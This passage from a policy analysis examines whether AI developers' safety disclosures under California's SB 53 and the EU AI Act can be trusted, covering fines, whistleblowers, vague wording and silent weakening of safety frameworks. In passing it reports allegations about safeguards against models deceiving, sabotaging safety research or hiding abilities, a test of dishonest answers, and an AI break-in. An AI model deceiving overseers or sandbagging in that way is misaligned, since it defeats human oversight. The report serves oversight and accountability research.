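| EU, 5% | €15 million | 63% | 1.4 | 59% |
| EU, 10.4% | €31 million | 34% | 2.7 | 73% |

On these figures, California's fine alone gives her no reason to believe a mandated reassurance, while the EU could make one as informative as voluntary publication by roughly doubling the chance of punishment. This result depends heavily on how much developers are assumed to gain by lying. If lying were worth at most $100,000, California's fine would deter half of the developers willing to do it. The calculation also leaves out publicity, which may be a more serious threat than the fine in California. A company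 that sells to banks and hospitals might easily afford a $1 million fine but still dread a court ruling that it had lied about safety.

### Who would notice a lie in California

The 5% figure is a guess, and research on corporate fraud suggests why the true figure could be low. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light in normal times. The estimate uses the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Those companies had to be audited, and investors studied their accounts for profit, whereas far fewer people are in a position to catch a false claim about a pathogen test.

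SB 53 does little to change this. ARI, an American advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI was arguing for stronger federal rules, but the text of the Act supports its objection, since legislators dropped the proposed audits. Ziosi is more positive about the law's design but still concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

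The Attorney General has general powers to investigate companies, and at the end of September 2026 he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), added that the department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. A subpoena can produce emails and test records, but SB 53 gives the state no right to run its own tests on a model. The state would therefore find it hard to expose a developer that had kept misleading records or had avoided running a test likely to produce unwelcome results.

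### The AI Office's powers and staff

The EU's AI Office has better tools for detecting false statements. Gao (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Article 92 of the AI Act has let the Office access and evaluate models since August 2, 2026, so it can repeat a test if it doubts the result.

The AI Office began requesting information within weeks of the start of enforcement. Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Forkast, a weaker source, dates the requests to August 29 and reports that more than 30 providers received them, including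 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also reports that the AI Office imposed no fines in its first 32 days of enforcement, which is unsurprising because the companies had only just received the questions.

These requests should make lying riskier even if the Commission never fines anyone over them. Before August, a company could leave a gap in its documentation and hope nobody asked. It now has to answer or refuse, and either can lead to a fine. Officials also keep its answers on file and can compare them with later incidents or a whistleblower's account.

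The AI Office's main weakness is its shortage of staff. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit. If more than 30 providers received requests, the unit has little more than one person per provider, though many of those providers have no model with systemic risk.

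A panel of 60 independent experts can help, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An office of 40 people can probably investigate one or two developers thoroughly. It can't routinely repeat the tests in every model report, so most statements to it will go unchecked unless someone gives it a reason to look.

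### Employees who can report a lie

The person who knows that a disclosure is false most likely works for the developer. An engineer who sees a bad test result dropped from a report knows about the omission the same day, while a regulator might not find it within a year.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections apply only to a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include someone who tests models for pathogen risks, but probably not a colleague who trains the models, or who works in sales and sees the same result by accident. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, although AI companies often hire outsiders to test their models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened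 safeguards that critics wanted.

Covered employees have fairly strong protections. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

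SB 53's narrow definition of "covered employee" matters less for reports of false statements than for reports of other dangers. California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report violations of the law, and SB 53 expressly keeps that protection for staff who aren't covered employees. A salesperson who told the Attorney General about a false safety statement would be reporting a suspected violation, so the general law should apply. SB 53 also protects reports of serious dangers that break no law, but only when a covered employee makes them.

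SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not mention foreign governments, so a safety researcher who took the same evidence to Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't rely on that protection. British officials would have to depend on the researcher going to the Attorney General and the Attorney General acting on the report.

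The EU has opened more reporting channels. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models can report suspected violations through a secure whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider through a separate channel, and they may notice when a model behaves differently from its documentation. The public can use another tool to complain about providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission promises to keep all this information confidential, which should encourage people to come forward but also means that a foreign government won't learn what they reported.

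### An early test of SB 53

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect, from outsiders who had read OpenAI's own documents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

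OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

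OpenAI's defence in this case would depend heavily on which violation the Attorney General tried to prove, though ambiguous wording in the framework would help the company either way. If he argued that OpenAI had made a false statement about complying with its framework, the company could say that it had relied on a reasonable reading in good faith. Good faith would be no defence to a claim that it had failed to comply, but the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the framework really required the safeguards.

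The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has apparently announced no finding on the allegation since, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known as of early December 2026. The office might have found no violation, might still be investigating, or might never have started, so the official shouldn't treat its silence as a finding in OpenAI's favor.

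Foreign officials can take some encouragement from how the allegation against OpenAI arose. SB 53 turned OpenAI's framework into a legal commitment, and an outside group with no special access could compare it with the model's safety report. Readers abroad can make the same comparison. It can reveal where a company's documents contradict each other or fall short of its promises, but not whether a developer has invented or concealed a test result.

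California has since sued OpenAI over a different matter, the Hugging Face break-in, but the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the Act, considers this omission a mistake. A foreign government can therefore expect Californian developers to face some legal pressure under other laws, even though nobody has tested SB 53's own penalties.

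### Evidence from securities law

There is far more evidence on company accounts, which governments have regulated for much longer. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) separated the effect of a new disclosure duty from the effect of enforcing it. In 2005 the EU began to require listed companies to use a common set of accounting standards, known as IFRS, and many other countries adopted them around the same time. If investors trusted the new accounts more, shares should have become easier to trade, because buyers would have worried less that sellers knew something they didn't. The paper therefore examined measures of liquidity such as the bid-ask spread, which is the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share.

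Across all the countries, mandatory IFRS reporting had little effect on liquidity. The gains that did occur were concentrated in five European countries that had also made substantive changes to enforcement: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Countries that already had strong institutions but made no such change saw little benefit. Companies that experienced the change in enforcement but did not switch to IFRS at the same time had gains similar to those of companies that experienced both changes.

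That last comparison is the most useful because it suggests that enforcement mattered more than the new standards. The researchers caution that something else may have changed along with enforcement in the five countries. Stronger enforcement also doesn't catch everything. Germany set up a panel in 2005 to examine companies' accounts, and the panel was still investigating the payments company Wirecard when it collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing.

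If AI safety works the same way, California's new duties will give readers little more reason to trust what developers publish until someone checks it. The EU may offer a rough test, since its duties started in August 2025 and its enforcement powers a year later. Someone with access to the filings, such as the AI Office but not the official in London, could compare how specific and accurate they were before and after those powers began.

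Jordan Siegel's *Can Foreign Firms Bond Themselves Effectively by Renting U.S. Securities Laws?* (2005) is closer to her situation because it concerns enforcement across a border. A company from a country with weak courts can list its shares in New York and agree to follow American securities law. In theory, this "rents" a stricter legal system and reassures investors who distrust the one in the company's home country. Siegel found that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, nor minority shareholders had effectively enforced the law against these foreign companies.

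Siegel then studied Mexican companies in detail. Some insiders exploited the weak enforcement and went unpunished, even though their companies were listed in New York. Other companies came through an economic downturn with clean reputations and later had privileged access to long-term outside finance. He concluded that reputation explained the success of foreign listings better than the threat of American law did.

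An American developer that accepts the AI Act in order to sell in Europe is putting itself under foreign law in much the same way. The comparison isn't perfect, because the AI Office can demand access to a model and keep it off the European market. The Commission can also threaten a far larger fine than California can. But the developer's staff, internal messages and unreleased models are mostly in the United States, so California is much closer to the evidence and the Commission is less likely to prove a lie. The official shouldn't assume that a €300 million maximum fine makes statements to the Commission reliable until the Commission has shown that it can catch a false one.

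### Investors can sue, but foreign governments can't

Securities law also relies on people who have no counterpart in SB 53. Investors who lose money because of a false statement can sue the company without a regulator's agreement. They can also sell their shares if they become suspicious, which lowers the price and warns other investors. Some traders profit by betting against companies whose accounts look wrong, so they will pay to investigate them. Shareholders in a listed developer such as Google's parent, Alphabet, could do all this over a false safety claim, but only if it affected the value of their shares. A lie that endangered people abroad without hurting the share price would give them little to sue over.

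Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so a foreign government misled by a false statement cannot bring a case itself. The Attorney General may be reluctant to act against a company that matters to the state or the country. The foreign government could ban the product from its own market, but it would need its own evidence. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and nothing in the Act appears to stop a foreign official from doing so. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the official's.

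## Legal caution, boilerplate and weakened commitments

SB 53's penalties also affect honest developers, which can lower their legal risk by disclosing less or by making claims too vague to be proven false. If a company's lawyers recommend this, an official in London who reads its disclosure gets a document that is true but tells her very little.

### How liability makes wording vaguer

If a developer writes that its model gave novices no help with making a pathogen in a 60-person trial, an investigator who obtains the records might find that only 40 people took part. If the developer writes instead that it "takes biological risk seriously", the investigator has no specific claim to check. SB 53's good-faith exemption protects reasonable mistakes, but most lawyers would still prefer wording that never requires their client to rely on it.

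A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, and good faith is no defence for a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer promises an outside laboratory 20 working days with every new model, releases twelve models a year, and has a 5% chance of falling short each time because of delays, it has a 46% chance of breaking the promise at least once that year. If it had promised only "appropriate external testing", it could have given the laboratory the same access and almost never been in breach.

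SB 53's fines are too small to deter much lying, but they may still make a large developer hedge its commitments, because a broken promise can be much easier to detect than a false claim. A company may hide a bad test result for years, whereas anyone can see that its model report describes 12 days of outside testing when it promised 20 in its framework. SB 53 may therefore put more pressure on an honest company that makes specific promises than on a dishonest one that conceals its results.

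A developer can also weaken a promise before breaking it, because SB 53 requires developers to justify such a change but doesn't forbid it. For example, a developer that expected to fall short of its promised 20 days of outside testing could cut the figure to five and explain that the testing had become more efficient.

### One sentence written two ways

Here is an invented sentence of a kind common in safety frameworks:

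> We evaluate our models for biological risks and apply appropriate safeguards before deployment, consulting external experts where warranted.

A specific version might read:

> Before any customer can use a new frontier model, 50 people without biology training will attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, and 50 others will attempt it with only an internet search. If the model raises the success rate by more than ten percentage points, we will not release it until an outside laboratory has spent 20 working days trying to defeat its safeguards. On the day of release we will name the laboratory and publish both success rates.

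| What the official wants to know | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| What result would worry the developer? | No answer | A rise of more than ten percentage points |
| What would it do about that result? | Apply "appropriate" safeguards | Hold the model back until an outside laboratory has tested it |
| Who else could confirm this? | Unnamed experts, if there were any | A laboratory she can contact |
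| What would show that it broke its word? | Almost nothing | Missing figures, a shorter test or an early release |

Some made-up figures show how much information she loses. Suppose that 40% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones would write the specific version, and that the rest would write the vague one. The specific version has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises her belief that the developer is careful from 50% to 80%. The vague version lowers it to 40%. Now suppose that legal advice reduces the shares writing the specific version to 12% and 3%. The specific version would still raise her belief to 80%, but she would rarely see it. The vague version would lower her belief only to about 48%, because 88% of careful developers would now write it too.

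Developers can have good reasons for vague wording. A specific threshold, such as ten percentage points, could turn out to be wrong, and a developer that had committed to a particular trial might have to keep running it after someone had invented a better one. The developer could also choose a task on which its model was sure to do badly, but a reader could at least see which task it had chosen and object.

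### Vague wording before SB 53 took effect

In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues published their low scores for twelve companies' frameworks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development, and it wasn't clear who had the final say. Several measured their risks relative to competitors', so the industry could lower its standards together without any company breaking its commitments.

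Immature science excuses vagueness about probabilities better than vagueness about who makes decisions. Every company knows which of its managers can stop a release, even though nobody knows exactly how to measure the chance that a model escapes control. The best practices from all twelve companies would together have scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% on governance, yet the median governance score was only 20%.

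The scores measured whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more useful to companies for managing their own risks than to outsiders for holding the companies accountable. They also thought it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. That uncertainty gives lawyers another reason to avoid firm wording.

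### Changes that developers didn't announce

A framework's score can't show whether its commitments will last. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of the frameworks from the twelve companies that published one after the Seoul summit, and each company's own account of its changes. The corpus has 43 framework files and nine related documents. Seven companies had published at least two labelled versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

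A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Changing "will" to "may" was material, for example, but rewording a sentence at the same strength was not. Zhu classified a material change as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn which commitment had changed and in what direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment or its general class but not the direction or substance of the change, and silent if the account didn't identify the change at all.

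The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account doesn't identify. With M material changes, of which S are silent and P partially announced, the two versions of the rate are:

- strict: (S + P) / M
- lenient: S / M

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account, and these eight contained 392 material changes. Of those changes, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30%, and the strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%. Zhu found no account of any kind for the other four pairs, all from xAI.

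Companies also weakened commitments much more often than they strengthened them. Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict reading, 70% of these weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

One change directly concerns foreign governments. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework said the company would "continue to enable external research and government access". The April 2025 version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not list this change among the twelve items in its changelog. A British official who relied on the changelog would not have known that OpenAI had dropped a commitment her own institute might have used.

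In September 2025, Google DeepMind made a threshold harder to check by replacing a reference to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with one that mentioned only acceleration from "historical rates". In the accompanying announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu counted this change as partially announced. Meta was more open about a larger change, stating in its changelog that the consequence of reaching its high-risk threshold had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

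The length of a company's account seemed to matter less than how many separate changes it listed, though eight pairs are too few to be sure. A redline, which marks every edit to the text, works better than a long account or a long list of changes. In one Anthropic revision that Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two prose accounts omitted two of them on a strict reading.

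### How reliable the figures are

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings made up about 48% of all material changes, so Zhu's results don't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. A new commitment may also matter less than the one it replaces, and Zhu didn't compare their importance. Changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment counted as weakenings, but excluding them only lowers the 75% to 70%.

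The finding that companies announce weakenings less often is less certain, because it depends on how partially announced changes are counted. If they count as announced, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were unannounced, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies usually hinted that they had loosened something, but often not clearly enough for a reader to find the change.

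No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. A Claude model first coded the 710 rows, and Zhu, who had designed the coding rules, then settled the codes for 244 of them individually. Three repeat runs by the same model differed from at least one of the resulting codes on 249 rows, so Zhu re-examined all of those. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Their codes closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material, but agreement on whether companies had announced them fell below a standard minimum for even tentative conclusions. The re-examination and a follow-up review cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate only fell from 67% to 64%. The official therefore has more reason to trust the strict figure.

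Two revisions by Anthropic, which makes Claude, account for 42% of the changes behind the silent revision rate. Leaving Anthropic out lowers the weakening share from 75% to 67%, so the models' results show no obvious bias towards Anthropic. But models from one family may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people would be.

The 64% figure also depends on which revisions were counted. It excludes Anthropic's redlined revisions, where readers could see every edit, and xAI's revisions, which came with no account of the changes. The study has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether banks or airlines do better when they revise their safety policies. A silent change also isn't evidence that a company meant to hide it.

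### Whether the laws caused the weakening

Most of the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found can't be due to SB 53's penalties. According to the dates in Zhu's corpus, the latest framework that each of the twelve companies had at the time came out before Governor Newsom signed the Act. Developers may have expected regulation, but they weren't yet liable for anything they wrote.

The timing doesn't suggest that the Act caused the weakening either. In revisions that companies completed before January 1, 2026, 78% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. The strict silent revision rate rose from 60% to 67%. Both differences are weak evidence about cause, because there were only three accounted pairs before that date and five after. Still, SB 53's duty to justify changes hasn't visibly made them easier to find.

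Microsoft offers the only clear case of a weakened commitment linked to regulation. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog described the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require an annual review, so a legal minimum appears to have led Microsoft to weaken a stronger voluntary commitment. However, a longer gap between internal discussions is a fairly small loss.

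xAI's revision of June 2026 is more suggestive. The company had said it would deploy a system only if its rate of dishonest answers on a test called MASK was below one in two. It replaced this with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each "systemic risk" with a margin of security, which is close to the vocabulary of the EU rules. The old limit was generous, since a model could have lied 49% of the time and passed, but an outsider could check it. The new wording may have come from lawyers drafting for Brussels, though xAI has published no explanation that would settle the matter.

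Zhu counted 44 material changes in the June revision but found no justification of the kind SB 53 requires. The lack of a justification is a concern in itself, though it doesn't prove a breach, because Zhu may have missed a statement. The Attorney General could investigate this kind of omission without access to a model.

The most prominent weakening came in February 2026, when Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy version 3.0 dropped an earlier commitment to pause development or deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report two reasons that the company gave, neither of which concerns legal liability. The first was that if Anthropic stopped while less careful competitors carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting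 that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

A company has little reason to disclose that its lawyers objected to a promise, so a foreign official can't rule out such an objection. But Anthropic had already been changing its promises before SB 53 applied. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that the company might have abandoned an early promise when it released Claude 4 Opus. Anthropic's version-history page didn't highlight the change, though a redline linked from that page discussed it.

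Williams and Freund also found that version 3.0 kept Anthropic's existing safeguards but weakened its commitments about the future. For example, the commitment to security strong enough to stop other states from stealing a model's weights became a recommendation for the whole industry. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, partly because the old policy had an escape clause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The official may agree but still regret losing a commitment, because she would have learned something important about Anthropic if the company had ever broken it.

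### Anthropic's two frameworks

By then Anthropic had separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy. In December 2025 it said that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be. In the same announcement, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' transparency commitments couldn't later be "abandoned quietly".

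Anthropic states in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than any statutory sense, and that it addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic calls the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap public goals and "not hard commitments".

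The August report that the official was reading at the start was a voluntary disclosure, because Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk still applies to it. But if Anthropic stopped publishing such reports, it would probably violate only its own policy, provided that it published everything SB 53 requires in other documents.

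A court might not accept Anthropic's separation of its Responsible Scaling Policy from the document it designated as its frontier AI framework. The California Legislature defined such a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description whatever Anthropic calls it, in which case the Attorney General could seek a penalty if Anthropic broke it. Anthropic could reply that it designated another document and that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense. No court has yet had to decide the question.

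For now, the official should treat a specific commitment in the compliance framework as something Anthropic is prepared to defend in court. She can infer little from a subject's absence from that document, because Anthropic may have included only what the law required. The voluntary policy is a better guide to what Anthropic's managers believe and what they might do next, but they can abandon its goals more easily. It would be a good sign if a goal moved from the voluntary policy into the compliance framework with its numbers unchanged.

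She also has to read both Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework. Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy no longer covered radiological and nuclear risks or mentioned cyber operations, but the compliance framework covers all of these. Someone who read only the voluntary policy might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had stopped managing these risks.

Details can disappear when a commitment moves between the documents. Anthropic's voluntary policy had included a commitment to develop plans for security audits, with independent validation of its risk assessments, sample checks of its controls and tests by expert outside attackers. Zhu found that version 3.0 of the policy no longer contained these commitments, and that the nearest equivalent in the compliance framework was a statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently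 reviewed". The new wording is firmer in one respect, because it describes what the company does rather than plans it intends to develop. But it gives the official less detail about what an audit covers, and she couldn't learn from Anthropic's account of the revision where the commitments had gone.

Anthropic revised the compliance framework three times between March and July 2026, each time changing some of the thresholds it uses to classify risk. It published a changelog, but Zhu found that it had removed the three earlier versions from its portal. SB 53 doesn't expressly require a developer to keep old versions online. An official who didn't save the earlier versions has to rely on Anthropic's description of the changes.

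### OpenAI's legal baseline

OpenAI made a similar split on May 28, 2026. The company says it designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its older Preparedness Framework still describes its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the new document.

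Three months before OpenAI separated its SB 53 framework from its Preparedness Framework, the Midas Project alleged that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI now names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, so it could argue that a future breach of the Preparedness Framework alone carries no penalty. There is no evidence that the dispute caused the split, and Anthropic made a similar split before any such allegation. Whatever the reason, a foreign official can no longer assume that the best-known safety document is the one that binds the company.

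The new document describes some dangerous capabilities more specifically than it describes OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI's highest cyber tier covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. An outside expert could test a model against much of that description. But OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains", which doesn't commit it to consulting anyone. It also says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but determining whether a model has crossed a threshold involves a "holistic judgment". In an investigation, OpenAI would therefore have more room to defend its decisions than its descriptions of what each tier means.

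Legal duties also seem to have led to some candour. The EU's Code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation, a risk that a company choosing its own topics could have left out. OpenAI admits that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk.

In Zhu's corpus, only Anthropic and OpenAI have separate compliance frameworks. Microsoft and xAI each revised a single document instead. Using a single document makes it easier to know which text counts, but gives the company more reason to remove any promise it doesn't want a regulator to enforce. Templates could make compliance documents more alike. METR (2025) released a public-domain template for safety frameworks under the EU's Code, with example language and placeholders. It should help small companies cover the required subjects, but officials who find its example sentences in a framework should give them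 less weight than the parts the company had to write itself.

### When US companies had to disclose their risks

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, but since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required most listed companies in the United States to describe their main risks every year. Before then, these disclosures were voluntary. A 1995 law protected companies from lawsuits over forecasts that turned out wrong if they attached "meaningful cautionary statements". Courts refused this protection when the warnings were boilerplate, too cryptic for ordinary investors, or not updated when the risks changed.

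Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared annual reports from 1996 to 2010 by companies at high and low risk of a securities-fraud lawsuit. While risk disclosure was voluntary, the companies more likely to be sued wrote more about their risks, changed the text more from year to year and used more readable language. After disclosure became mandatory, the other companies improved on all three measures, which narrowed the gap.

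The mandate therefore improved disclosure by companies that previously had little reason to make an effort. A foreign government might hope for the same from AI developers that published little before SB 53. But as companies' disclosures became more alike, readers could learn less from the differences between them. When disclosure was voluntary, companies at high risk of lawsuits published risk factors that were significantly more informative about the later riskiness of their shares than other companies' were. After the mandate, there was no statistically significant difference. Nelson and Pritchard interpret this as weak reporters catching up, though the same result could arise if strong reporters' disclosures had become less useful.

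In these findings, the threat of lawsuits went with fuller and clearer warnings, which seems to contradict the idea that liability makes companies vague. A research summary by the American Accounting Association helps explain this by separating two kinds of lawsuit. Lawsuits over misstatements can discourage companies from disclosing information that could later be used against them, while lawsuits over insufficient disclosure encourage them to say more. The 1995 law rewarded companies for specific warnings. SB 53 punishes false statements and broken promises, but it offers no comparable reward for writing a specific framework instead of a vague one that covers the required subjects. It could therefore lead to vaguer wording than the American securities rules do.

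A mandate can also encourage voluntary disclosure. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) summarises a study of companies that had avoided disclosing risks before a 2005 mandate. After the mandate, these companies issued more forward-looking statements because their managers thought doing so carried less legal risk. An AI law might have a similar effect if it gave some protection to developers that published specific forecasts of their next models' capabilities.

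Nelson and Pritchard also describe research on the opposite change, from mandatory to voluntary disclosure. In 2008 the Commission exempted companies worth less than $75 million from certain disclosure requirements. Cheng and colleagues (2013) found that shares in companies that kept disclosing voluntarily still became harder to trade, though less so than shares in companies that stopped. Investors apparently put some value on the legal duty itself, perhaps because a company that discloses by choice can stop whenever the news is bad. Foreign governments that reason the same way would have grounds to trust a system card less if federal law overrode SB 53, even if the card's contents didn't change.

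Companies kept using boilerplate after the 2005 rule, and in 2010 the Commission was still urging them not to copy and paste from earlier filings. Even so, the disclosures carried some information about risk. Campbell and colleagues (2014), whose results Nelson and Pritchard summarise, found that companies with longer risk sections between 2005 and 2008 later had more volatile share prices. The length of a report on an AI model wouldn't necessarily indicate risk, because a long report may reflect a risky model, a diligent safety team or a cautious legal department.

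Specific wording seems more useful than length. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used an algorithm to score how specific companies' risk factors were. When the risk factors were more specific, investors reacted more strongly and analysts seemed better able to assess the company's underlying risk. Companies were less specific when they had more to lose from revealing information to competitors. Most leading AI developers are in that position, so the official shouldn't assume that a vague report comes from a careless company.

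Specific wording can also mislead. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which investors were more willing to invest after reading specific descriptions of a risk's causes, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. Specific descriptions of the consequences had the opposite effect. A detailed explanation of how a model might escape control could likewise make an official feel that the developer could manage the problem, even though the developer had shown only that it understood it.

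Readers may also miss changes from one year's text to the next. In *Lazy Prices*, Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found that American companies that changed the wording of their regular reports tended to have worse share returns afterwards, although investors barely reacted when the reports came out. Those investors had money at stake and could look up the previous year's filing in a public archive. For safety frameworks, the closest thing the official has to such an archive is the corpus that Zhu released.

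## Confidential filings, public reports and what reaches foreign governments

Zhu's corpus contains only documents that developers published. Developers also file documents that public authorities keep confidential, including some that an official in London would most like to read. A filing can't change her mind if nobody may show it to her, however truthful the threat of a penalty makes it. California, the EU and China each have rules about who else can see these filings, and none of those rules gives a foreign government a right to see them.

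### What California keeps confidential

SB 53 produces three kinds of confidential document: reports of critical safety incidents, reports from whistleblowers, and summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents, saying that publishing them could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. That makes sense for a report on a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, but the exemption has no time limit, so it also covers a report on a flaw that the developer fixed years ago.

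California's Attorney General or its Office of Emergency Services may send incident and whistleblower reports to the state Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Foreign governments are not among the listed recipients. The Act doesn't expressly forbid sending them a report, but a cautious state lawyer would probably treat the list of recipients as complete.

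The official is therefore most likely to receive a report through Washington. The developer has up to 15 days to report to California. California then decides whether to share the report with a federal agency, and that agency decides whether to share it with Britain. The Act sets no deadline for California's decision. If California and the agency each passed on half of the reports they received that mattered to Britain, only a quarter would arrive, some of them weeks old.

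Foreign governments may also receive some warnings directly under SB 53. Its 24-hour warning about imminent danger must go to an appropriate authority, and the Act's examples are law enforcement and public safety agencies "with jurisdiction". The Act doesn't require the authority to be American. If a model were about to shut down a hospital's systems in Manchester, the developer could reasonably conclude that it should call the British police. Nobody has tested that reading, and it would apply only in an emergency.

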